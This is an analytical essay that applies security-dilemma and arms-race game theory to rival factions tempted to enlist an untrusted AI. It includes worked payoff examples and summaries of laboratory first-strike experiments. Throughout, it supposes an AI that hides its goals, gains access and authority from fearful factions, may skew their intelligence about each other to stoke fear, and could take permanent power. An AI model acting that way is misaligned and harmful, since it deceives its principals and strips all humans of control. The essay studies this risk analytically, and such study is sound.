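# How mutual suspicion drives rival factions to enlist untrusted AI

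## The spiral model, the deterrence model and the case of an untrusted helper

Pre-emptive enlistment occurs when one side in a rivalry accepts help from an AI system that nobody can vouch for, because it suspects the other side has already done so or is about to. The subject combines two fields of research. AI safety researchers study systems that might pursue goals of their own and hide them. Scholars of war have studied since the middle of the twentieth century why rivals who would both rather live in peace so often frighten each other into arming or fighting.

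Suppose two coalitions claim the government of the same country after a disputed election. Both could get help from the same AI system, which plans operations, breaks into networks and runs supply lines better than any human staff. Neither trusts it. Its developers cannot show that it would behave the same way with real power as it did in tests, and advisers on both sides warn that a system with access to ministries, money and weapons might end up controlling them permanently. Each coalition would gladly do without the AI if it could be sure that the other would too. Then a defector tells the northern coalition that the southern one has been giving the system its military maps for a month. The southerners deny it, but they would do so whether or not it was true. If the northern leaders now open their own files to the AI, the south will hear of that too, probably as an exaggerated rumour.

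The two coalitions are factions, meaning any organised sides in a rivalry, such as states, companies, parties or claimants to power. A faction enlists the AI when it accepts the AI's help against a rival and gives it access, resources or authority in return. Takeover risk is the chance that the AI then ends up with power that no human faction can take back. How the north should respond to the rumour depends on why the south might have gone to the AI. In the study of war, the spiral model describes a rival that is frightened and needs calming, and the deterrence model describes one that is ambitious and needs stopping.

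### The frightened rival and the ambitious one

The German-born political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in a 1950 article. Groups with no common authority above them must protect themselves, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less safe, so they gather more. The cycle can occur even if no group means harm. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he traced it to psychology. A leader feels his own fear vividly and knows that he means no harm, but he cannot grasp that the other side has no way to be sure of his intentions. Butterfield thought this predicament lay behind all war. Herz disagreed, and the usual counterexample is the Second World War, in which Germany's rulers wanted conquest.

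Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, developed the argument into two opposed models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises them clearly. In both models, war results from a government's mistake about how the other side will react. In the spiral model, the mistake is to punish. One side threatens or penalises the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other side becomes angry or afraid and behaves worse, so the first decides the punishment was too mild and increases it. Two sides with only minor differences can go to war this way, so the model's advice is to conciliate.

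In the deterrence model, the mistake is to concede. The rival concludes that its threats extracted the concession and makes new demands backed by new threats. When the conceding side finally stands firm, the rival takes the warning for another bluff and goes too far. The model therefore advises yielding nothing. According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the model assumes that the rival is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and fully understands that the defender only wants to keep what it has. It also assumes that the rival reads concessions as weakness and takes a retreat on one issue as a forecast for all the others. The advice weakens if any of these assumptions is wrong. Jervis thought the two camps in the Cold War argument disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted but had no deep disagreement about how international politics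 works.

The standard example of the spiral model is the Anglo-German naval race before 1914. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its sea lanes open, and any fleet able to do that could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that Grey was half right. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own navy threatened German trade, whatever they intended.

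Munich is the example for the deterrence model. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed that Hitler could take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and within six months his troops were in Prague. Jervis traces the British error to the First World War, which British leaders thought was a mistake that skilful conciliation could have avoided. That made them ready to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a contented Germany, but in Jervis's words it "helped destroy Europe".

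Historians still dispute the first example, since some hold that German leaders wanted expansion and provoked the war on purpose. Glaser points out that this alone would not refute the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that insecurity was not what made Germany want to expand. The northern coalition faces the same difficulty. Even with proof that the south had enlisted the AI, it would not know whether the south had done so out of fear.

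### When fear does the most harm

Jervis's 1978 article examines why the security dilemma is deadly in some periods and mild in others. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, counts it among the most influential articles on international relations of the previous 25 years. Jervis starts from Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag by working together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will chase the rabbit if he doubts the others. Jervis thinks the dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of the worst outcome, staying at one's post while someone else leaves. A hunter who voices his suspicion makes the problem worse, because he gives the others a reason to suspect him.

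Jervis found an example of this reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, and concluded that Britain should build. He left out the case in which neither built. A staff paper on whether to enlist an untrusted AI could likewise leave out the case in which neither side enlists one, and nobody reading it would notice an error in any line.

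Two conditions decide how sharp the dilemma is. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence, so that it is better to move first. Before 1914 most decision makers thought it did. They expected a short, cheap war and believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, and each side knew the other believed this too. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis writes that if they had known the power of the defence beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. The second condition is whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other and get early warning of aggressive ones. The most dangerous world is one in which it is better to move first and defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones.

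Critics of this scheme object that most weapons serve both purposes and that nobody can reliably measure the balance between attack and defence. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, partly agrees. His *Causes of War* argues that real first-mover advantages are rare in modern history but belief in them is common, so the mistaken belief explains more wars than the advantages themselves. Nobody has measured how large or lasting a lead the first faction to enlist an untrusted AI would gain, so leaders will act on what they believe about that lead.

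Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, also complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and he separates three causes that call for different cures. In the first, which he calls the spiral as tragedy, a state makes no mistake. It knows that its precautions will threaten its neighbour, and takes them because it sees no other way to be safe. (Glaser's later article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* makes the related point that the security dilemma gives the spiral model its rational foundation.) The second cause is a false theory about people. Leaders like Kaiser Wilhelm II thought that threats make others give way, when states more often band together against whoever threatens them. The third is ignorance of what the other side cares about. In 1950, American forces marched towards the Yalu River without grasping that China saw a vital interest in keeping them far from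 it. Better history and more attention to the rival's point of view can cure the second and third causes, but the tragedy needs a change in circumstances. Our two coalitions are at risk of all three, but a northern leadership that fully understands the AI's dangers and enlists it anyway is in the tragic case.

Glaser's main correction is that the two models treat two questions as one. The first is whether a rival is greedy, meaning that it wants more than safety requires, and the second is whether it feels insecure. The spiral model assumes a rival that is insecure but not greedy, the deterrence model assumes one that is greedy but secure, and neither covers a rival that is both greedy and insecure. Threats make such a rival more afraid, while concessions encourage it to demand more. A sensible policy would refuse its demands while giving it as little as possible to fear, which in military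 terms means strong defences and few means of invasion. Glaser adds that the same policy often suits a government that does not know which model applies. Governments are usually in that position, and a faction with only a rumour to go on certainly is.

### Reassurance that a deceiver could not afford

If fear is part of the problem, one side has to convince the other that it means no harm, and this is harder than leaders expect. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that statesmen usually find other countries' intentions hard to read but think their own are plain, so they treat the other side's alarm as a pretence. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson treated protest as a sign of guilt, saying that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should remember the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues.

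Words alone do little to reassure a rival, since a faction with hostile plans would say the same things. A costly signal is an act of restraint that such a faction would lose too much by imitating. Jervis's article gives good examples, though it doesn't use the term for them. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which hindered any army crossing the border, including its own. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, giving up ships it would have needed to attack across the ocean. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which it would have needed as bases for an attack on Japan. The bargain held for more than a decade.

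In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a procedure for rivals who trust each other too little even to negotiate. One side announces a small concession that the other can check, invites a matching one, and carries out its own on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything. If the other side matches it, the next concession is larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first responds in proportion and then renews the offer. Throughout, the first side keeps enough strength to survive a betrayal. Jervis similarly advises breaking one large transaction into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it has not. He also recommends inspection, which cannot prove what a rival will want in future but can relieve the immediate worry.

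A believer in the deterrence model will answer that an ambitious rival will take the first concession, give nothing in return, and wait for the second. This may happen, but because the steps are small, the first side loses little and learns something about the rival. The procedure depends on each side being able to see what the other has done.

### What changes when the step is enlistment

Jervis's hope that peaceful states will get warning of aggressive ones depends on the decisive weapons being slow to procure and hard to disguise. Battleships, for example, take years to build, in yards that foreign attachés can watch. But a faction can enlist an AI by handing over a set of passwords. In the present American-Chinese rivalry over AI, each side can count many of the other's data centres from above, but satellite images don't reveal what permissions a system has inside them. Secrecy also hurts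 a faction that has kept away from the AI, because it can't prove its innocence when a careful deceiver would also leave no evidence. Van Evera draws a further reason for secrecy from the history of first strikes. Where moving first seems advantageous, states conceal both their strength and their grievances for fear of setting off an attack, which leaves diplomats working with false information.

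Enlisting an AI also looks the same whether a faction means it for defence or attack, because an AI that can find the holes in the faction's own network can also find them in its rival's. A faction might confine the AI to a narrow protective job, which would be a real limit, but an outsider could not easily see that limit and the faction could quickly lift it. Jervis's second condition therefore fails almost completely. If leaders also believe that the first to enlist gains a lasting lead, they are in the worst of the worlds he describes.

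An untrusted AI, unlike a battleship, might also gain from an arms race. If it has goals of its own and wants more access or computing power, the factions will give it more for its help as their fear of each other grows. If it also supplies their intelligence about each other, it can influence how much they fear. Neither classic model includes such a third party. In the ordinary security dilemma, a state's new weapons make it safer until its neighbour responds, but a faction that enlists an untrusted AI may be less safe from the first day, even if its rival never finds out.

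The two models can also be applied to the AI itself. According to the MIT teaching note, concessions are most dangerous when the other party is strong, has large aims beyond those it declares, and can use what it is given to take more. An AI that hid its ambitions and received money, data and authority would meet all three conditions. If the human rival is merely frightened, the sound course is to reassure the rival and be firm with the AI, whereas pre-emptive enlistment does the reverse. This depends on the AI having such aims, and in the case under discussion nobody knows whether it does.

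Finally, if the AI takes power, it takes it from everyone, including a faction that never used it. In Jervis's framework, anything that makes mutual defection worse strengthens the case for cooperation, and here both sides could lose everything. If mutual defection is the worst outcome of all, the Stag Hunt becomes a game of Chicken, where a player who is sure that the other will defect has reason to hold back. It would follow that a faction which takes the takeover risk seriously should be less willing to enlist the AI after learning that its rival has done so.

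That conclusion holds only if a second enlistment would add much to the danger the first has already created. If the northern leaders believe the south has given the AI all it needs, abstaining would do little to protect them from the AI and would leave them weaker against the south. They may then decide to enlist it too. The shared danger therefore restrains a faction much less once it thinks the harm is done. How likely the south's enlistment must seem before the north follows depends on how much the north stands to lose to the AI by enlisting it and to the south by abstaining.

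### How rarely fear has started a war

The record of actual wars gives little support to the idea that fear produces sudden first moves. A state starts a pre-emptive war because it believes an attack on itself is imminent, and a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position years later. According to Betts's *Striking First* (2003), Dan Reiter's 1995 article, subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen", found only three pre-emptive wars in the past century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six Day War of 1967.

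*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) gives a best estimate that 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. Lindley combines the two kinds because his databases do not record how imminent a threat was, and he counts any war that a satisfied state began against a dissatisfied one. If Reiter is anywhere near right, most of Lindley's cases are preventive. Van Evera's *Causes of War* counts seven major wars since 1740 that plausibly stemmed from the dangers of a first-move advantage, real or imagined. His count is broader than Reiter's because he includes the harm that concealment does to diplomacy. Pre-emption is uncommon by any of these counts.

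Pre-emptive war is rare for fairly clear reasons. Betts notes that the costs of war are certain while the enemy's attack never quite is, and preparations for war look much the same whether they come from aggression or fear. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, an introductory text, uses bargaining to explain that a first strike makes sense only when its advantage exceeds the whole cost of fighting, which it seldom does. Leaders may also fear being blamed for striking first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's prime minister Golda Meir refused her chief of staff a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she feared that Washington would not help the side that had fired first.

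Most of these restraints don't apply to enlisting an untrusted AI. Nobody dies on the day, allies can't withdraw their support over a password they don't know the AI was given, and the faction can tell itself that it has taken a precaution it can later reverse. The danger is that the AI may eventually take over, and leaders under pressure tend to discount a danger that may never materialise. Arming on suspicion is a closer comparison, and its record is less reassuring. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's files, describes the Manhattan Project as a pre-emptive race against "supposed" efforts in Nazi Germany. Lindley found that the states in his pre-emptive and preventive group had on average less than half the power of those they attacked, which he reads as a sign of desperation. By the same reasoning, a faction that is already losing has the strongest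 motive to enlist an AI.

Reiter's result still has some force, because it shows leaders waiting in crisis after crisis when a simple reading of the theory would have had them strike. Jervis explains when they can safely wait. A state that would survive being cheated doesn't need to guess what its rival will do, because it can let the rival move first and then respond. Before the northern coalition opens its files to an untrusted AI, it should ask whether it is in that position. If it could discover a southern enlistment in time to recover, a rumour of one is a reason to investigate. The pressure to act on the rumour comes from the belief that the side that enlists second has already lost.

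## A worked example: how much suspicion is enough to make a faction enlist

A small game shows how strongly the north must suspect that the south will enlist AI before the north does better by enlisting it too. All the numbers are invented, because nobody knows the true ones for any real AI system.

Suppose control of the government is worth 1 to the coalition that wins it and 0 to the one that loses. An AI takeover is worth 0 to both, so each leadership considers it no worse than defeat. If neither side enlists the AI, each has an even chance of winning. If only one enlists it, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and if it doesn't, the enlister wins nine times in ten. If both enlist it, the takeover risk rises to 60 per cent, and each side again has an even chance of winning if the AI doesn't take over. Each side chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. The north's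 expected payoffs are as follows.

| | South abstains | South enlists |
|---|---|---|
| North abstains | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| North enlists | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The 0.45 is a 50 per cent chance of no takeover multiplied by a 90 per cent chance of winning. The 0.20 is a 40 per cent chance of no takeover multiplied by a 50 per cent chance of winning. The north would abstain if it were sure that the south was abstaining, because 0.50 is more than 0.45, and would enlist if it were sure that the south had enlisted, because 0.20 is more than 0.05.

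The north usually isn't sure whether the south has enlisted. Let p be the probability that it has. Enlisting leaves the north 0.05 worse off than abstaining if the south has abstained, and 0.15 better off if the south has enlisted. Enlisting is therefore better when 0.15p is greater than 0.05(1 − p), which happens when p is above 25 per cent. The north enlists above this suspicion threshold, although it believes that doing so gives the AI at least an even chance of taking the country.

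Small changes in the assumptions move the threshold a long way. If a lone enlister wins only 70 per cent of the time, enlisting alone is worth 0.35 and abstaining alone is worth 0.15. The north then loses 0.15 by enlisting if the south abstains and gains only 0.05 by enlisting if the south enlists, so its threshold rises to 75 per cent. Better defences against AI-assisted attack would raise the threshold in this way.

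Beliefs about takeover matter as much. If the north puts the risks at 45 and 55 per cent instead of 50 and 60, enlisting alone is worth 0.495, almost as much as the 0.50 from mutual abstention, and the threshold falls to about 3 per cent. A five-point change in an estimate that nobody can check is therefore enough to turn a leadership that waits for decent evidence into one that acts on almost any rumour. If the north puts the first risk below about 44 per cent, enlisting alone is worth more than 0.50. The north is then an unconditional enlister, because it does better by enlisting whatever the south does. Suspicion no longer causes its decision, even if its leaders say that the south forced their hand.

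The result also depends heavily on the assumption that takeover is no worse than defeat, which might suit leaders who expect prison or death if they lose. If they instead consider takeover as bad as victory is good, and give it a value of −1, their threshold for enlisting rises to about 92 per cent. With the original values, if the north knew that the south had enlisted its AI, the shared danger would stop the north from doing the same only if a second enlistment raised the takeover risk from 50 per cent to more than 90.

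### Four worlds for two racing states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) vary similar quantities in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of what it builds, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win, and unlike some earlier modellers they allow the harm to be larger.

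Four "worlds" result. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, each state would pause if it were sure the other would too, but fears that its rival will race while it waits. In Safe Harmony, both pause because neither finds the gamble worthwhile. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races, hoping to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show what moves states from one world to another. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that superintelligence can be built, the states are in Preemption as long as losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. They are in Trust when that ratio is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher. Doubling the paper's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and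 2.2, because a state that is unsure of winning has less reason to sprint. If the uncertainty stays low but the loser gets 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the boundaries are about 0.8 and 5.9.

The gap between the states also matters. If losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, evenly matched states are in Trust. If one state's lead is large enough that it would win 88 per cent of the time when both behave alike, the pair moves to Subversion. The leader can now risk pausing, while the laggard's best chance is to cut corners.

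With their threshold of 25 per cent, the two coalitions are in Trust. If the takeover risk were 15 per cent, both would enlist regardless, unless they thought a takeover at least 1.8 times as bad as winning is good. That ratio is close to the boundary of 1.6 between Preemption and Trust, although the two games have different structures.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual pause may be nearer than people assume because alarm about AI has grown since 2023. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has grown, but it doesn't show that any government now rates the cost highly enough to have crossed a boundary. Their model also takes each state's beliefs as given, so it can't show how much mistrust would wreck a pause in the Trust world, or how that mistrust would grow.

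### How a few reckless factions can draw in the rest

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written at the American research organisation RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether small fears can multiply because each side also fears the other's fear. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may guess that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence.

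Schelling found that fear doesn't multiply in this way if both sides calculate coolly and know the basic odds. In his game, mutual peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has a known chance of attacking without good reason. If that chance is 20 per cent for each, both do better by holding back, while at 80 per cent both attack. The tipping point is 50 per cent, and below it, worrying about the other side's worries gives neither side more reason to attack. Similarly, if everyone knew that 10 per cent of possible rivals were unconditional enlisters and that all the others had a threshold of 25 per cent, the others would abstain because 10 per cent is below their threshold.

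He did find conditions in which fear compounds. One is nervousness, if the householder's hand shakes more as the burglar looks more frightened. Another is a collective decision in which members have different breaking points, so more of them vote to attack as the danger grows. A third is a warning system that a government sets to react to weaker evidence as it becomes more afraid of surprise, which makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its rival then has reason to make its own system more sensitive.

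Fear can also compound among leaders who weigh the risks calmly, if they differ from each other and don't know how. Suppose the north doesn't know what kind of leaders the south has. There is a 10 per cent chance that they will enlist the AI unconditionally, and a 30 per cent chance each that their threshold for enlisting is 8, 35 or 60 per cent. The south is equally uncertain about the north, and both sides know these probabilities.

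Because some leaders enlist unconditionally, each side must expect at least a 10 per cent chance that the other will enlist. That exceeds the lowest threshold, 8 per cent, so leaders with that threshold enlist too, and the expected chance rises to 40 per cent. This exceeds the next threshold, 35 per cent, so the next group enlists and the chance rises to 70 per cent. That exceeds the highest threshold, 60 per cent, so everyone enlists. No provocation is needed, because all of this happens in the leaders' reasoning before either side acts.

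If the chance of an unconditional enlister is only 5 per cent, and every other kind of leadership has a threshold of 8 per cent or more, no other kind reaches its threshold and expected enlistment stays at 5 per cent. Both sides might still enlist if something else led each to expect it of the other, but the chance of an unconditional enlister is no longer enough by itself to make them do so.

Small differences of opinion can produce such a cascade. In the coalition game, leaders with thresholds of 8, 35 and 60 per cent think the takeover risk from enlisting alone is about 46, 53 and 62 per cent, and ten points higher if both sides enlist. If the middle group thought the risk was 56 per cent instead of 53, its threshold would be about 45 per cent and the cascade would stop at 40 per cent. Better evidence that the AI is dangerous could therefore prevent many enlistments by persuading only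 a fraction of leaders, provided they were already close to deciding against enlisting.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) proves a more general result about two governments that must each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. A very few governments have costs so low that they would build in any case, and all the others build too if the paper's "multiplier condition" holds. The condition is that, for every possible cost, the probability that the rival's cost is no higher, multiplied by the damage a government suffers if only its rival builds, is at least as large as that cost.

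Suppose a government loses 100 if only its rival has the weapon and gains 1 if only it does, and its cost of building is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80. Only governments with costs below 1, or one in eighty, would build regardless. Those with slightly higher costs then build in case they are facing one of these, which gives governments with even higher costs a reason to build, and so on up to 80. In the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no government would want to change, everyone builds, though almost all would have preferred that nobody did.

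This result is harsher than the cascade among the coalitions, where lowering the share of unconditional enlisters to 5 per cent stopped the spread. That cascade could stop because the coalitions' thresholds have gaps between them, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's model there is always a government whose threshold is just above that of the last one to give way. The contagion in their model stops if governments with low costs are rare enough compared with those with higher costs, or if everyone knows one side's true preferences. The danger therefore depends on how many factions are reckless and how many fairly cautious ones are close to their thresholds.

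### What a rumour does to the threshold

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, separate three kinds of ignorance. Mistrust is uncertainty about what your rival wants or can do. Misperception is imperfect observation of what it has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what it has perceived, or how much it trusts you. In the story of the coalitions, the north doesn't know whether the southern leaders are unconditional enlisters (mistrust), and the defector's report may be false (misperception). The south doesn't know that the north has heard the report, so it can't tell why northern behaviour has suddenly changed (misunderstanding).

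Their basic game has the same form as the coalitions' game. They set the payoff for mutual peace at 1 and for mutual conflict at 0, with g as the payoff for attacking a peaceful rival and l as the loss from being attacked while peaceful. Peace is possible only if each side's mistrust is no more than (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). On this scale, the coalition payoffs give a g of 0.83 and an l of 0.5, so the threshold is again 25 per cent.

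Trust also has to be mutual. Suppose everyone knows the northern leaders would never enlist without a reason, but their suspicion of the south is above the cutoff. The north will enlist, and the south, knowing how much the north suspects it, must enlist too.

Now suppose the north receives an intelligence report that the south has enlisted. There is a 5 per cent chance that the southern leaders would enlist whatever the north does; otherwise they would abstain. The north's intelligence service always detects a real enlistment, but it also reports a false one in 10 per cent of cases where there is none. Before the report, the north's suspicion is 5 per cent, far below its threshold. After the report, the chance that the south has really enlisted is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34 per cent. The report is still probably wrong, but the north's suspicion is now above its threshold, so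 it is rational for the north to enlist.

If false alarms occurred in more than about 16 per cent of innocent cases, the same report would leave the north's suspicion below 25 per cent, and the north would abstain. An unreliable source can do less harm than a moderately reliable one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss this effect and credit James Fearon with emphasising it.

They also find that letting the sides move in turn often makes peace easier. If the north moves first and the south can see what it did, the north gains nothing by enlisting alone, since the south will follow. The north must then choose between mutual enlistment, worth 0.20, and abstaining in the hope that the south does too. If the south never misreads its move, the north should abstain unless its suspicion is above 67 per cent. Moving in turn loses its advantage over simultaneous moves only if the south would mistake northern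 abstention for enlistment more than 56 per cent of the time. But their game assumes that the second player always sees a real attack. If the north could enlist in secret, its threshold would fall back to about 25 per cent.

When the game repeats and both sides can see how each move was read, two peaceable rivals eventually recognize each other as peaceable and settle into cooperation. If each sees only its own reading, a single error can trap them in conflict for good, because neither knows whether the other's hostility is a response to something it wrongly thought it saw. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, who put the spiral model into mathematical form, concluded from a one-shot game that tragic spirals between peaceable states are probably a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in repeated games such spirals can be fairly common even when misperceptions are very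 rare. Telling a rival what one believes it has done is therefore valuable, but intelligence services are seldom willing to do so.

### An ambitious rival in the same game

The deterrence model fits the same game if the south will enlist whatever the north does. Suppose the southern leaders put the takeover risk at 40 per cent if one side enlists and 50 per cent if both do. They then expect 0.54 from enlisting alone, 0.50 from mutual abstention, 0.25 from mutual enlistment and 0.06 from abstaining alone. Enlisting is better for them in either case, so no northern promise of restraint will change their minds. If the northern leaders mistake them for frightened neighbours and abstain, the north's expected payoff is 0.05.

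A threat may work where a promise doesn't. If the north can see an enlistment promptly and will certainly answer it with its own, the southern leaders get 0.50 by abstaining and 0.25 by enlisting, so they should abstain. The threat is believable because, once the south has enlisted, the north gets 0.20 by enlisting and only 0.05 by abstaining. The threat is less effective against a faction that is already losing. If the south would win only one unaided contest in five, mutual abstention is worth 0.20 to it and mutual enlistment 0.25, assuming the AI evens the odds, so it would enlist even if it were sure the north would follow.

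The same threat can push an innocent south into enlisting. Suppose the southern leaders share the north's original estimates, and the north's intelligence is so poor that it has a 30 per cent chance of reporting an enlistment whether or not one has happened. The north announces that it will act on any such report. The south then expects 0.365 if it abstains and 0.375 if it enlists, so it enlists. Without the threat, a south that trusted the north would have abstained. How well a threat deters therefore depends on how closely the north's response matches what the south does, and the match may be poor because enlistment is easy to hide.

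To choose between reassurance and threats, the north needs evidence about why the south would enlist. Timing is useful evidence, because a frightened faction should become interested in the AI after alarming news about its rival, while an ambitious one may have approached the AI before any such news. Leaked estimates of the takeover risk would be better evidence. If the south's own advisers put the risk to a lone enlister at 30 per cent, its leaders don't need suspicion to justify enlisting.

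Such leaders may enlist the AI because they think it is safe, not because they are greedy. Both classic models take the rival's motive to be fear or ambition, but leaders who think the AI is safe might respond best to evidence about the AI itself. If the north can persuade southern advisers that the risk to a lone enlister is 50 per cent rather than 30, the south will no longer enlist unconditionally and will abstain as long as it trusts the north.

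A signature on a treaty is weak evidence of peaceful intent, because the ambitious south described above would also prefer its rival to abstain. Its reaction to inspection is better evidence. It gains 0.04 by secretly breaking a mutual abstention and loses 0.25 if the north finds out and enlists in reply, so it does better to keep its word if inspectors have more than about a 14 per cent chance of catching a secret enlistment in time. A south that signs and then refuses even modest inspection probably has something to hide, although it might be protecting unrelated military secrets. Baliga and Sjöström don't try to settle the dispute between the spiral and deterrence models, and they acknowledge that their own model assumes distrust is the problem.

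### Which reassurances work

In theory, words can do more than the first section's account of costly signals suggests. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each government sends a free message, conciliatory or aggressive, before deciding whether to build. Intermediate governments, which mainly want to match the other side's choice, send the aggressive message. The reluctant majority send the conciliatory message sincerely, and the few determined builders send it to deceive. If both messages are aggressive, neither side builds, because a determined builder would not have sent that message. If both are conciliatory, reluctant governments hold back, and a determined builder takes advantage of them. If the messages differ, both sides build.

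If deceivers are rare enough, the majority accept the risk of meeting one, and the exchange reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. It does this by removing the middling governments from the conciliatory group, which leaves a gap that stops the contagion.

This arrangement is delicate, and there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of both sincere and insincere conciliation. They class Britain's attempt to avoid a naval race with Germany in 1912 as sincere. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but the Germans took a hard line and the race followed. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect the limit. Talk is also useless if the advantage of moving first is so great that a side would strike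 a rival it knew to be peaceful, or if the trouble is a faulty warning system rather than doubt about motives.

When talk fails to reassure a rival, a faction has to take a risk. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) found that costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy actors will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The coalition payoffs make this condition hard to meet. A faction with the original estimates that wins its rival's trust can move from mutual enlistment at 0.20 to mutual abstention at 0.50, a gain of 0.30. The ambitious south can win the north's trust and then enlist alone, moving from 0.25 to 0.54, a gain of 0.29. Both would risk almost the same amount to be trusted, so the north learns almost nothing from the mere fact that a gesture is risky. A south that was surer of the AI's safety would risk more than an honest one.

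The gesture has to make cheating less attractive to a south that intends to deceive. Suppose the south puts its power stations and telephone exchanges under joint guard, so that a lone southern enlister would win only 60 per cent of the time instead of 90. Cheating is now worth 0.36 to the ambitious south, below the 0.50 it gets by keeping its word. An honest south gives up nothing that it meant to use. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory volunteers and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

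Schelling drew a similar lesson from his game. If a side's ability to surprise its rival makes the rival too nervous, it should visibly weaken that ability or pay to improve the rival's alarm system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. In the coalition game, a side can likewise help its rival defend its networks against AI-assisted attack, which raises the rival's suspicion threshold.

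### First strikes in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people with no quarrel attack each other out of fear. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) paired anonymous participants and gave each of them 1,500 yen. For 60 seconds, either could push a button. The first to push paid 100 yen, made the other lose 1,000, and disabled the other's button. If neither pushed, both kept everything. Almost half pushed. When only one of the pair had a working button, and so had no attack to fear, just one participant in 26 pushed it, which indicates that most people in the first version attacked out of fear rather than spite.

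A participant who pushes needlessly loses 100 yen. If both push and each is equally likely to be first, each gets 950 yen on average, compared with 500 for a participant who is attacked without pushing. The payoffs here therefore also imply a threshold: pushing earns more on average once the chance of an attack is above about 18 per cent. In another part of the study, the researchers sorted participants into arbitrary groups, and 32 per cent attacked members of the other group while 29 per cent attacked members of their own, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both rates are above 18 per cent, so the participants who pushed were right to be afraid, but only because so many others were afraid too.

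*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the button game with 176 Japanese undergraduates and weaker stakes. Each participant started with 1,000 yen and a victim lost 500, which raises the threshold to about 33 per cent. Only 19.3 per cent attacked, and the rate was the same whether or not the partner belonged to the participant's own group. The attack rate fell, as the theory predicts, but the two sets of participants may have differed in other ways. At that rate, those who struck would have earned more on average by waiting. Thirty per cent of men attacked, compared with about 5 per cent of women. Two leaderships with identical payoffs might likewise have different thresholds because their members differ.

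The button game lasts a minute, which leaves no time to build trust. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) gave pairs many rounds in which to accumulate earnings. In any round, a player could deactivate the other, who then lost everything earned so far, could expect much lower payoffs in future and could no longer strike back. The researchers used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and they found that mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

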